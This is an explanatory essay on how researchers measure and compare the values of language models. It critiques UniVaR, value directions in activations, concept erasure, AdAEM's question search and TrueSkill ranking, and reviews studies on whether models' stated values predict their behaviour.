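The only label used to train UniVaR is the combination of model and language that produced each answer, so no answer is labeled with the values it expresses. In the example above, suppose that A and B have identical values. An embedding that recorded only values would give all the views the same similarity, and the loss would be 0.69. If the embedding also recorded that A tends to open with a disclaimer, the loss could fall to 0.13. Training therefore separates the two models by a habit of wording, even though their values are the same.

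The eight training models included two fine-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B. These two may well have similar values, but the loss treats them as no more alike than any other two models.

It also means that an embedding that identifies the source model more accurately is not always better. If many models favour the same things, an embedding that captures only values should often fail to tell them apart.

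Researchers who study authorship use almost the same training to learn writing style. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues examined a network that brings texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023). In one experiment they masked the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, which hid nearly half of the text. The network was still almost as good at finding other texts by the same author. They concluded that such networks rely largely on style, though their embeddings probably also contain a little information about topic.

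Authorship researchers usually worry that a network will learn topic instead of style. If one author writes about football and another about cooking, the network can tell them apart by topic alone. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) therefore draws texts by different authors from the same conversation. UniVaR controls for topic similarly, since its models answer questions from a common list. But authorship researchers control for topic to make the network learn style. UniVaR can still use either values or style to identify a model when topic is controlled.

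Translation and paraphrasing don't remove this problem. Sun and colleagues' classifier still recognised models after another model had rephrased or translated their answers. Accuracy on four open models fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text. UniVaR's paraphrasing step is weaker still, because it rewords only the questions and leaves each model to phrase its own answers.

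### Do the controls rule out style?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two checks. The first was a negative control, a test on material where no value difference should appear. They gave the models questions that involve no values, such as a request to implement a search algorithm in Python, and tried to identify the source of each answer. The second looked for traces of translation. They took English sentences from the European Parliament, some of them translated from other languages, and tried to identify the language each sentence came from.

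| Test | UniVaR | Ordinary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source, value questions | 20.4% | 1.0 to 4.0% |
| Naming the source, questions without values | about 2.6% | 2.6 to 6.6% |
| Naming the original language, plain sentences | 8.4% | 12.3 to 17.6% |
| Naming the original language, question-and-answer format | 17.1% | 13.8 to 27.0% |

The fall from 20.4% to 2.6% is good evidence against the explanation that UniVaR recognises a general style that each model uses everywhere. The answers without values contained clues to their source, since ordinary embeddings identified their source at least as well as UniVaR did. Sun and colleagues also found that style carries over between sets of prompts. Classifiers trained on one collection and tested on another were right 88 to 99% of the time. If UniVaR had learned that kind of style, it should have done better on the Python question and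 others like it.

The control doesn't rule out a style that appears only in answers to questions about opinions or advice. For example, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compare ChatGPT's answers in English and Chinese to a question about whether to take an experimental vaccine. The English answer begins "As an AI assistant, I cannot provide personalized medical advice", while the Chinese one recommends vaccination to anyone eligible. The researchers describe this as a difference between freedom of choice and social responsibility, but the English answer could also come from a habit of adding disclaimers to medical advice. Such a habit would help identify the model on many value questions but would not appear in its Python code.

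UniVaR may also work badly on questions unlike those it trained on. Wang and colleagues describe this problem in their masking experiment, where they trained on masked text and tested on normal text. If performance had dropped sharply, they could not have told whether the missing words or the difference between training and test text had caused it. UniVaR trained only on value questions, and a request for code is very different from those.

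Part of UniVaR's low score on plain sentences in the translation test probably came from the unfamiliar format. Its accuracy doubled, from 8.4% to 17.1%, when the researchers put the sentences into a question-and-answer format closer to its training data. The new format also supplied extra text, which helped every embedding, but the others improved only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. In the question-and-answer format, UniVaR still picked up fewer traces of translation than most of the others, but more than GloVe, a simple word embedding, which scored 13.8%.

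A more convincing control would keep the form of the questions but remove the values. "Should I save this picture as a PNG or a JPEG?" has the same form as "Should I give my money to charity or save it?" If UniVaR could identify the source of answers to the first question nearly as well as it could for the second, it would be relying on how models give advice. A researcher could also test the embedding with edited answers. If the embedding captures values, changing a few words to reverse an answer's recommendation should move its embedding a long way, while rewriting the answer in another model's style should hardly move it.

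In an experiment that comes close to this, Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small model with English training data, to prefer answers that other models had given in Chinese over answers given in English. Over 3,000 training steps, Phi-2's distance from the English answers on UniVaR's map rose from 3.5 to 8.3, while its distance from the Chinese answers fell from 9.7 to 5.0. Its advice also changed, for example by giving more weight to tradition. However, Phi-2 learned from whole answers, so it could copy their phrasing as well as their values. By the end, its advice on whether to laugh at a friend's joke included the sentence "This can promote the promotion of friendship". The shift on the map could have come from the change in values, the awkward English or both.

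Independent tests are scarce. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system for cultural awareness on the same source-naming task. The system scored 19.9 to 23.7% on the four sets of questions, compared with 17.5 to 21.5% for UniVaR. But the UniVaR figures are identical to the original ones, so they do not appear to come from a new test. The comparison also uses the same identity labels, so it can't show whether either system measures values.

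### Learning a value from matched examples

The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) mentions choosing training examples that differ only in the feature of interest as an alternative to identity labels. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for Schwartz's ten values in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They looked in a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, for a direction that corresponds to a value.

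GPT-4o first wrote examples for and against each value without further restrictions. For security, the positive examples often contained words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", which were rare in the negative ones. A classifier trained on these examples would partly have learned to detect the topic of digital security. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive examples, 22 were not among the most frequent in the negative examples.

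They then had GPT-4o write a matching negative example for each positive example. The characters' actions had to express the opposite value, but the scene, pronouns and sentence structure had to stay as similar as possible. A pair for security might be "Mara locks the door before she goes to bed" and "Mara leaves the door open when she goes to bed". The number of frequent words found in only one of the two sets fell from 22 to 8, and the remaining words, such as "safe" and "secure", were mostly about the value itself. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged 95 to 99% of them suitable.

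For each value, a linear classifier learned to separate the activations e of the two kinds of example:

P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

The weights w point from the negative examples towards the positive ones. Dividing w by its length gives the value direction v = w/‖w‖. About 100 pairs of examples were enough.

As a check, Jin and colleagues listed the words that each direction makes a Llama model more likely to write. The achievement direction gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and hedonism gave "indulge" and "treats". The lists for security and power mixed related words ("security" and "politician") with seemingly unrelated ones ("Installing" and "however"). They also pushed the model's activations along each direction as it wrote, which made its answers favour the chosen value more often than the other methods they tested. This suggests that the directions influence what the model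 writes. But GPT-4o wrote the training examples and test questions and judged the answers, so if it misunderstood a value, the error could have gone unnoticed.

This work was designed to control a model's values. Comparing two models takes another step because each has its own activations, so a score of 2 along the security direction in one model can't be compared with a score of 2 in another. A researcher could feed both models' answers to a third model and measure where the answers fall along its security direction. This would also work for commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't see. The third model would need the same checks as any other value scorer.

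### Removing a known nuisance

Another approach leaves the embedding model alone and removes an unwanted feature from the embeddings afterwards. *Concept erasure* requires a label C for that feature, such as the language or source of each text. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used a version called LEACE, which looks for the matrix P that

minimises E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

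where X is a text's embedding. The first part keeps the change to the embeddings as small as possible. The second makes the average embedding the same for every value of C, and after that no linear classifier can predict C better than by always giving the same answer.

Fan and colleagues took summaries of Swiss court cases in German and Italian and looked for the closest match to each one. With one embedding model, the closest match was the same case in the other language only 18% of the time, because summaries in the same language were closer together. After they erased information about language from the embeddings, this rose to 83%. Erasure did not hurt performance on unrelated tests.

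Using LEACE to erase the name of the model that wrote each answer would also erase differences in stance between the models. If A supports the congestion charge more often than B, part of the difference between their average embeddings is a difference in stance. LEACE makes those averages equal, so a linear measure of stance would then show no gap between the models. The label to erase has to be a nuisance, such as the use of lists or the language an answer was translated from. LEACE can't remove a habit that nobody has labelled, and Fan and colleagues found that it did not help when there were dozens of labels with only a few texts each.

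Labelled nuisances are often related to stance too. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this creates an unavoidable conflict. Suppose 80% of answers with lists support the charge, compared with 30% of answers in plain prose. Let F be the average embedding of supporting answers after erasure and G the average for opposing answers. If lists leave no trace among answers with the same stance, the averages are

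with lists: 0.8F + 0.2G

in prose: 0.3F + 0.7G

The difference is 0.5(F − G). Ordinary erasure requires this difference to be zero, so F = G and a linear classifier can no longer tell support from opposition. If F and G differ, some trace of the lists must remain among answers with the same stance. Erasure can remove that trace and still preserve stance only when lists are equally common among supporting and opposing answers.

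He and colleagues propose a variant that equalizes the averages for lists and prose within each stance separately, which allows F and G to stay apart. They tested it on images, including chest X-rays, where the aim was to detect collapsed lungs while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. The variant recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost, and it let through about as much information about the tubes as LEACE did. To use it on answers about the congestion charge, a researcher would first have to label a sample of them by stance, so it can't replace a value scorer.

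Linear erasure also leaves patterns that a more flexible classifier can find. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents a stronger method and measures how much useful information is lost as more of the unwanted feature is removed. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) try to limit this loss by allowing only changes that keep an embedding similar to those of natural texts. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), researchers have had to choose between linear methods with proofs and nonlinear ones that work better but guarantee little. The paper offers a nonlinear method with guarantees that hold under certain conditions. Linear erasure may be enough for comparing average stances, because after erasure any linear score has the same average for lists and prose in the data used to fit the method. This guarantee does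 not cover nearest-neighbour comparisons.

### Are value directions pure?

A direction can pass sensible checks and still combine different qualities. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic good. They described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68 sentences, they added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch, to each action. People easily distinguished the qualities, and their ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

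For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. It rated a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Its ratings of what the objects were worth correlated more with morality (0.73) than with their actual prices, but grammar and price hardly affected its moral ratings.

Some models had only one of these problems. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated grammar almost independently of morality, but their price ratings correlated with morality at 0.46 and 0.28. Embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families also mixed these qualities, so an attempt to measure values from an embedding may pick up grammar or price as well.

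Cho and colleagues then looked for the cause in the activations of open models. To find the moral direction, they subtracted the average activations for 48 bad actions from those for 48 good ones. They found the directions for grammar and price in a similar way. The moral direction predicted human ratings of 464 other scenarios, and none of the three directions tracked irrelevant qualities such as the size of animals. Yet at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. The correlation between morality and price changed sign with the layer, from 0.37 at an early layer to −0.80 at a middle one.

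Reversing the moral direction while the model ran made its grammar and price ratings more accurate. At the best layer, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information had therefore been interfering with these judgments. The researchers reversed the direction because removing it had not worked reliably, and they do not know why. They also warn against suppressing morality as a general solution, since this could harm a model's behaviour in other ways.

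They did not test Schwartz's values, but the same confusion could easily affect measurements of those values. In a matched pair for benevolence, the person who helps a neighbour is usually also doing the morally better thing. Both examples have the same scene and sentence structure, so Jin and colleagues' controls would not prevent a classifier from learning moral approval in general. If model A's answers scored higher than model B's on benevolence, A might only be describing more good deeds of any kind.

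To test whether a direction tracks a value or its moral worth, a researcher could write sentences that vary the two independently, as Cho and colleagues did with morality and grammar. For security, one pair could contrast a safe job with a risky business, both morally acceptable. Another could contrast two ways of staying safe, such as locking a door and locking out a neighbour who needs help. A good security direction should separate the first pair and give both sentences in the second pair about the same score.

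## Can test questions be chosen to bring out value differences?

A test question can't reveal value differences if every model gives the same answer, however accurate the scoring. DeepSeek and GPT-4, for example, both answer that a city should invest in firefighting equipment for the sake of security. Duan and colleagues use this example to explain why they built AdAEM, which searches for questions that models answer differently. They argue that developers have already trained most models to favour widely shared values, so models respond in much the same way to a statement such as "fairness should be promoted" but are more likely to differ on "overworking should be allowed".

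Duan and colleagues described the method in a 2025 preprint. The final version, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, lists Jing Yao as first author and adds Zhicheng Dou as an author. In its abstract, they no longer give the number of questions or models, but they announce the release of the code and questions.

### What the search tries to maximise

AdAEM measures how far apart the models' values are on a question x with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each model with the average of all the models:

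JSD = Σᵢ αᵢ · KL[pᵢ(v | x) ‖ p_M(v | x)], where p_M = Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ(v | x) is the distribution of values that model i expresses, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The divergence is 0 if all the models have the same distribution. It can't become infinite, because p_M gives some probability to every value that any of the models expresses. For two equally weighted models, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If A supports the congestion charge 90% of the time and B 10%, the average is 50% and the divergence is about 0.37 nats.

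The full objective has two terms for each model:

Σᵢ { αᵢ · KL[pᵢ(v | x) ‖ p_M(v | x)] + (β/2) · Σᵥ |p̂(v | x) − pᵢ(v | x)| }

The first is the *informativeness* term, which adds up to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second is the *disentanglement* term, where p̂(v | x) is the distribution of values in the question. For example, "Should the city protect everyone's air by charging drivers?" already expresses universalism, and a model might just repeat it. This term favours questions on which the models express values that aren't already in the question.

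However, this term increases with the answers' distance from the question, not with the distance between models. If the question expresses universalism and every model answers in terms of security, the term reaches its maximum even though the models agree. It can also outweigh the first term. With the preprint's nine models and β = 1, informativeness can't exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.2, while disentanglement can reach 9.

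### How the search works

The researchers began with 1,535 general questions, such as "Do we need a better migration policy?", and treated each as a topic to explore. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. **Topic.** The program picks a topic that has produced high-scoring questions or that it has rarely tried.
2. **New questions.** A language model looks for a specific fact related to the topic, such as a law or a local custom, and turns it into a short yes-or-no question.
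3. **Answers.** Four relatively cheap models answer the question, and a value scorer labels the values in their answers. In theory, the method samples several answers and keeps those that best set each model apart. In practice, repeated answers varied so little that the researchers simplified this step.
4. **Refinement.** A language model sees the answers, their values and the question's score. It suggests improvements, such as making the question more controversial, and then rewrites it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat as long as the score rises by more than 0.5.
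5. **Final score.** Nine models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer the finished question. The result updates the average score of its topic.

Choosing the topic is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. The program picks the topic with the highest value of

Q + √(2 ln t / n)

where Q is the topic's average score so far, n is how often the program has tried it, and t is the number of rounds so far. After 100 rounds, a topic with an average of 5 from ten attempts gets 5 + 0.96 = 5.96. A topic with an average of 4.5 from two attempts gets 4.5 + 2.15 = 6.65, so the program tries that one next.

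The published settings don't quite fit this description. The detailed algorithm tries every topic once before repeating any, but the budget was 1,500 rounds for 1,535 topics, so a single run would never have repeated one. Yet Duan and colleagues report that the search gradually concentrated on fewer topics. They also ran it several times and added questions from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, so the actual procedure was probably more complicated. It produced 12,310 questions covering 106 countries.

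### How a question can score well without a value difference

A model expresses values only through its answers, so the method can't work with values alone. Duan and colleagues therefore include the answers y in the formula and maximise the divergence between the models' joint distributions of values and answers. By the chain rule, this divergence also includes differences in wording, so the search can find a large one without a large difference in values.

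For one answer y from model i that expresses value v, the score has four parts:

log pᵢ(v | y) + log pᵢ(y) − log p_M(v | y) − log p_M(y)

- *Value conformity*, log pᵢ(v | y), is high if the answer clearly expresses the value.
- *Semantic coherence*, log pᵢ(y), is high if model i is likely to give this answer to the question.
- *Value difference*, −log p_M(v | y), is high if the answer would be unlikely to express this value coming from the models as a group.
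- *Semantic difference*, −log p_M(y), is high if the other models are unlikely to produce the answer at all.

Semantic difference increases with unusual wording as well as unusual content. Averaged over model i's answers, semantic coherence and semantic difference add up to KL[pᵢ(y) ‖ p_M(y)], which measures the whole difference between the texts.

The other two parts don't necessarily correct this. When researchers can't see a model's internal probabilities, AdAEM uses a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer expresses a value. If the same classifier is used for every model's answers, pᵢ(v | y) and p_M(v | y) are the same number, so value conformity and value difference cancel. The score then depends on values only to the extent that answers expressing different values also differ in their text.

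In the following example, A and B answer two questions about the congestion charge. Each answer uses one of two phrases, regardless of which side it takes. The scores are Jensen-Shannon divergences in nats.

| Question | Support (A / B) | Use of phrase 1 (A / B) | Value difference | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 60% | 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 70% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

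The search would strongly prefer question 1, although only question 2 shows a value difference.

### The score the program used

The program didn't compute these probabilities directly. According to the preprint's appendix, it used a simpler reward:

reward = value conformity + value diversity + opinion diversity − ½ · disentanglement

*Value diversity* compares the sets of values that two models express. It divides the number of values in either set by the number in both, then adds up the results for all pairs of models. The printed formula would divide by zero when two models share no values, apparently because it has "min" where it should have "max". *Opinion diversity*, which replaces semantic difference, uses BERTScore. BERTScore compares two texts by matching the embeddings of their words, so, like other embedding measures, it can confuse wording and topic with stance.

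This reward partly addresses the objection, because it sums value diversity over pairs of models but only averages opinion diversity. With nine models, the sum covers 72 ordered pairs, so values probably influenced the reward much more than wording did, unless the researchers rescaled the parts.

It has two other problems, though. First, value conformity here counts how many different values one model's points cover, so a question can score well because every model mentions many values. Second, the reward subtracts disentanglement, whereas the theory adds it. The appendix defines disentanglement as the number of values in the answer that are not in the question, so subtracting it favours answers that repeat the question's own values, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. This may be a misprint, and the released code could show whether it is.

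The preprint reports no experiment that removes a single term from the score. A researcher could test the opinion diversity term directly by repeating the search without it and seeing whether the new questions divide the models' values more or less than before. As a negative control, a researcher could also run the search on two copies of one model, with one told to write in a different style. If many questions received high scores, the search would be responding to style.

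Questions chosen because they bring out differences in wording mostly waste space in the test. They don't create a false value difference by themselves, because the final comparison uses only the value labels. They could do harm if style affects the scorer, since the search would then favour questions that bring out the scorer's errors.

### The validity tests

Duan and colleagues ran several other tests. In the main one, they told o3-mini to reflect a particular value in its answers and checked whether its score for that value changed. The average score for the chosen value rose from 76 to 99, while scores for opposing values fell from 76 to 41. Tradition was the only chosen value whose score fell, from 98 to 95.

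AdAEM can therefore detect a strong push towards a value. But a model given such an instruction will probably bring up the value at every opportunity, a much larger change than the usual difference between two models. The test also can't show whether a model favours a value or only mentions it more often.

Two graduate students with backgrounds in social science compared 50 AdAEM questions with 50 general ones. On a three-point scale, they rated the AdAEM questions higher for controversy (2.47 against 1.88) and for bringing out values (2.46 against 1.87). Splitting the AdAEM questions into five random parts gave consistent results across the parts (Cronbach's alpha of 0.90), but all five came from the same search, so any fault in the search would affect them equally.

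Finally, the researchers gave four models AdAEM and three older tests. The older tests produced similar profiles for all four models, while AdAEM produced distinct ones. Duan and colleagues call the similar profiles implausible, partly because GPT-4 and GLM-4 come from different cultures. This reason assumes that models from different cultures have different values, which is part of what the comparison should test. Models from the United States and China could have similar values on many issues.

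### Which values a model mentions, and which side it takes

To compare 16 models, the researchers asked each one for its stance and three main points with short justifications. GPT-4o then judged whether each point reflected each of Schwartz's ten values, regardless of the stance, because the researchers reasoned that values show more clearly in a model's reasons than in its yes-or-no answer.

This separates values from stances, but it misses some sharp disagreements. If A supports the congestion charge because it cleans everyone's air, and B opposes it because it hurts low-paid workers, both express universalism and the comparison shows no difference. The scorer might also record that a model expresses security when it writes that safety is no excuse for surveillance, because the statement is about security even though it argues against giving security priority.

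*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) records two scores instead. The first, from 1 to 6, measures how far the behaviour in an answer fits a value, and the second, from −2 to 2, measures endorsement. A researcher could also use questions that set two values against each other, as *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2026) does. AdAEM's prompt already asks for a yes, no or neutral stance, so a researcher could report stances next to the value scores without asking the models more questions.

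A value then counts as present if at least one of the three points expresses it. The fixed number of points limits the effect of length on value counts. But a model that mentions universalism in all three points gets the same label as one that mentions it only in the last, even though models are prompted to list the points in order of importance.

Combining the points with OR also changes the size of the gaps. If each of an answer's three points independently has probability p of expressing a value, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)³.

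| Value | Share of points (A / B) | Gap | Share of answers (A / B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% / 50% | 30 points | 99% / 88% | 12 points |
| Rare | 10% / 5% | 5 points | 27% / 14% | 13 points |

The gap for the common value is six times the gap for the rare one before this step, but slightly smaller than the gap for the rare one afterward. False labels also accumulate. If the scorer wrongly labels 5% of points as expressing a value, it will wrongly assign that value to about 14% of answers in which no point expresses it.

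### From labels to a ranking

AdAEM turns the labels into scores with *TrueSkill*, a system that Microsoft developed to rank players of online games. Each model has a rating for each value, with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. On every question, the models that express the value count as beating those that don't, and TrueSkill updates the ratings. A model's final score is its average estimated chance of beating each of the others.

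These scores are relative. For any two models, the chances of winning add up to 100%, so the average score across all the models is always 50%. A model that scores 80% on security expresses it more consistently than most of the others, but the score doesn't measure how often any of them expresses it. Adding or removing a model can change all the other models' scores.

TrueSkill can also make a small difference look large. Suppose a test has only two models, and A expresses universalism on 52% of the questions and B on 50%. Both express it on 49%, A alone on 3% and B alone on 1%. If the ratings change only when one model wins, A wins three quarters of the matches that count, so its score will approach 75% and B's 25%, although their rates differ by two percentage points. The ranking is correct, but the gap between the scores is a poor measure of how differently the two models usually answer.

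*VALUEFLOW* (2026) offers some independent support for ranking. It had several language models rate how strongly texts express each of Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10, and some texts got strongly negative ratings from one model and positive ratings from another. Ranking the texts gave more stable results and agreed better with an existing set of value annotations. This advantage may not carry over to AdAEM, because its scorer never compares two answers. It gives a yes or no for each point, and TrueSkill produces the ranking afterwards.

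### Selection makes the gaps look larger

If a researcher picks questions because models differ on them, the average difference on those questions will be larger than on the topic as a whole. Part of that difference will be due to chance.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions about traffic policy. On 800 of them, models A and B both support the proposal 50% of the time. On the other 200, A supports it 90% of the time and B 10%. The average gap in support across all 1,000 is 0.2 × 80 = 16 percentage points.

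The researcher asks each question once and keeps it if the models take opposite sides. About 400 of the 800 questions pass by chance. About 164 pass of the other 200, on which the models take opposite sides 82% of the time. That leaves about 564 questions.

| Questions | Answers | Average gap in support |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Many from each model | 16 points |
| The 564 selected | The ones used for selection | 100 points |
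| The 564 selected | Many new ones from each model | 23 points |

Most of the overstatement comes from using the same answers both to choose the questions and to measure the gap, and collecting new answers for the measurement removes that part. The remaining increase, from 16 to 23 points, is a real difference on the selected questions. It is misleading only if read as the average gap on traffic policy.

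Chance probably matters less in AdAEM than in this example, because models answered its questions quite consistently. When Duan and colleagues put 800 questions to DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly, the sets of values in its answers overlapped by 0.86 on average, where 1 means identical sets. Still, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 would appear to differ on some questions, and a search for differences would tend to keep those questions.

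The results also depend on which models are used to select the questions. All four models in the comparison with older tests had been used to select AdAEM's questions, which gave AdAEM an advantage in separating them. The same problem affects the ranking of 16 models. A search that includes GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4 looks for questions that divide those two. If it doesn't include Gemini, it may miss questions on which Gemini stands out and so make Gemini look more typical than it is.

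### Is the average the right target?

Duan and colleagues reply to part of this criticism in their appendix. They want to help users compare and choose models, and argue that a test must tell models apart to do this. They accept that models share some values, but consider existing tests good enough for measuring those. *My Research Reflections 2025 Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), a blog post by one of AdAEM's developers, similarly says the aim is to reveal cultural and temporal differences between models.

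Choosing divisive questions is reasonable when the aim is to compare models. An exam meant to rank strong students can leave out questions that everyone answers correctly, as long as nobody takes a score of 40% to mean that a student knows 40% of the subject. Similarly, AdAEM can show that model A mentions tradition more than model B on contested issues, without showing that their values differ much overall.

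The defence doesn't cover the reuse of answers or the uneven treatment of models, because both can distort the ranking itself. It also doesn't settle which contested issues should count. The preprint reports that GLM-4 gave security a low priority on questions about technology but a high one on questions about beliefs. GLM-4's place in an overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the search kept.

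The usual remedy is to select questions with one set of data and measure differences with another. To compare A and B, the researcher can select questions using other models, so that the selection favors neither. If no other models are similar enough and A and B have to be used, the researcher should at least measure the gap on new answers from both. *Raising the Bar* presents GETA, an earlier method that generates test questions to suit each model's abilities. As a related check, the paper compares GETA's results with the models' behavior on questions the method did not use.

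Duan and colleagues could run part of this test with models they already have, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which do not appear among the models that chose the questions. If such models differed from each other about as much as GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4 do, question selection would be a less likely explanation for the gaps.

A researcher who also wants the average gap across all questions needs to measure some of the rejected ones. In the traffic example, the search rejects 436 of the 1,000 questions, and the average gap on these is about 7 points. The researcher could estimate that gap by collecting many answers from each model to a random sample of the rejected questions. Weighting the kept and rejected questions by their share of the total then gives an average gap of 0.564 × 23 + 0.436 × 7 ≈ 16 points.

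## Do measured value differences predict what models do?

Collecting new answers to the same questions shows whether a gap between two models repeats, but not what causes it. Suppose model A, unlike model B, opens every answer about a congestion charge with a warning about the cost to drivers, and the value scorer counts this as concern for their welfare. The gap will appear every time a researcher repeats the test, because the opening is a stable writing habit.

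Predicting what models do is a harder test of whether a measured difference reflects their values. If A really gives more weight to drivers' welfare than B does, that should also affect their answers when a user asks each model to choose between two transport budgets. If the gap comes only from how A phrases its answers to one set of questions, there is no reason to expect their choices to differ.

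The task used to test a prediction should differ from the original measurement in format and scoring as well as content. Otherwise, the same habit can mislead the scorer both times, and the prediction will succeed because of that habit rather than the model's values. For example, a researcher can count a model's choices between two budgets without interpreting any prose.

Theory can also supply predictions. A model that supports the charge for the sake of clean air should support it more strongly if it removes more pollution. Alexander and Kling (2026, *Validity Without Ground Truth*) apply tests like this to six models' answers about how much a good is worth. They stress that passing shows the answers are coherent but doesn't show they are correct.

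### Reliable self-reports that predict little

The questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models shows that scores can be highly repeatable without predicting behaviour well. Models' scores were almost the same from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965. To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 100 answers to ordinary prompts from each of the 25 models. Three language models rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

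The human raters and model judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, which is still far above 0.09.

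Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though 25 models are too few to rule out chance. Verbosity is a habit of style, so even a successful prediction doesn't show that a test has measured a value.

The correlations also depended on whether models or people judged the behavior. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire predicted behavior.

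Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched statements and behaviour more closely. They turned human questionnaire items on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness into statements about the advice a model gives. They then wrote scenarios in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that doesn't. The self-reports of 25 models often failed to predict how the models ranked in the advice they gave.

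All 25 models also placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how attractive the scenarios make the impulsive option. The ranking of the models doesn't have this problem, since they all faced the same scenarios.

A lack of measurement invariance may explain these failures. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* found a gap between models' stated values and the dialogue they generated even when they reasoned explicitly first, so a lack of explicit reasoning does not seem to be the cause.

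### From general statements to concrete conflicts

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* compared ten models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values with each model's 1,440 responses to conflicts between opposing values. In one conflict, which sets power against universalism, a country plans a dam that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream. The researchers centred each model's scores to reduce the effect of style.

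The models' priorities changed a lot between the questionnaire and the concrete conflicts, so the questionnaire did not predict well what a model would favour in a conflict. From the questionnaire to the conflicts, benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points on a six-point scale. Conformity and power fell in nine models, and universalism fell in eight.

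The measure could still be a good guide to how models differ, since a shift shared by all the models leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The main results don't show whether the models stayed in the same order on each value.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same situations for three tasks. Models rated each possible response separately, chose between the responses presented in both orders, and wrote an answer of their own. Of the 35 setups tested, 17 gave enough usable data to compare ratings with choices. In a typical one, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, counting ties as half. The link between ratings and choices passed all of the researchers' checks in ten setups.

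Models' written answers were harder to predict from their ratings than their choices were. A model's ordering of Schwartz's values in its ratings typically correlated at 0.73 with the ordering in its choices, but at 0.43 with the ordering in its written answers. Chetvergov and colleagues do not treat either figure as established, because the scorers found clear values in too few of the texts.

Models also strongly preferred their own earlier answers to the prewritten ones, often even when their own answers seemed to express different values from those in their ratings. This preference could come from a familiar style, so a model's choices can be predictable without being based on its values.

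### Twelve models, the same conflicts

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared models on value conflicts at a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. Language models turned the pairs into requests that no answer could meet while fully satisfying both values, then wrote two more versions of each request, one worded in favour of each value. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The process produced over 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of which were sufficiently different from one another.

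Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the requests. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each model's answer to a point on this scale. Each value's scores had a standard deviation, and the larger of the two was the scenario's measure of disagreement, with 1.5 or more counted as high. For example, the standard deviation is 1.5 if six models score 5 and six score 2. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

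Claude 4 Opus also listed the values that set each model's answer apart from the others. On the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok for emotional depth, and OpenAI's models for efficiency and professional excellence. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others, but this did not vary clearly by company.

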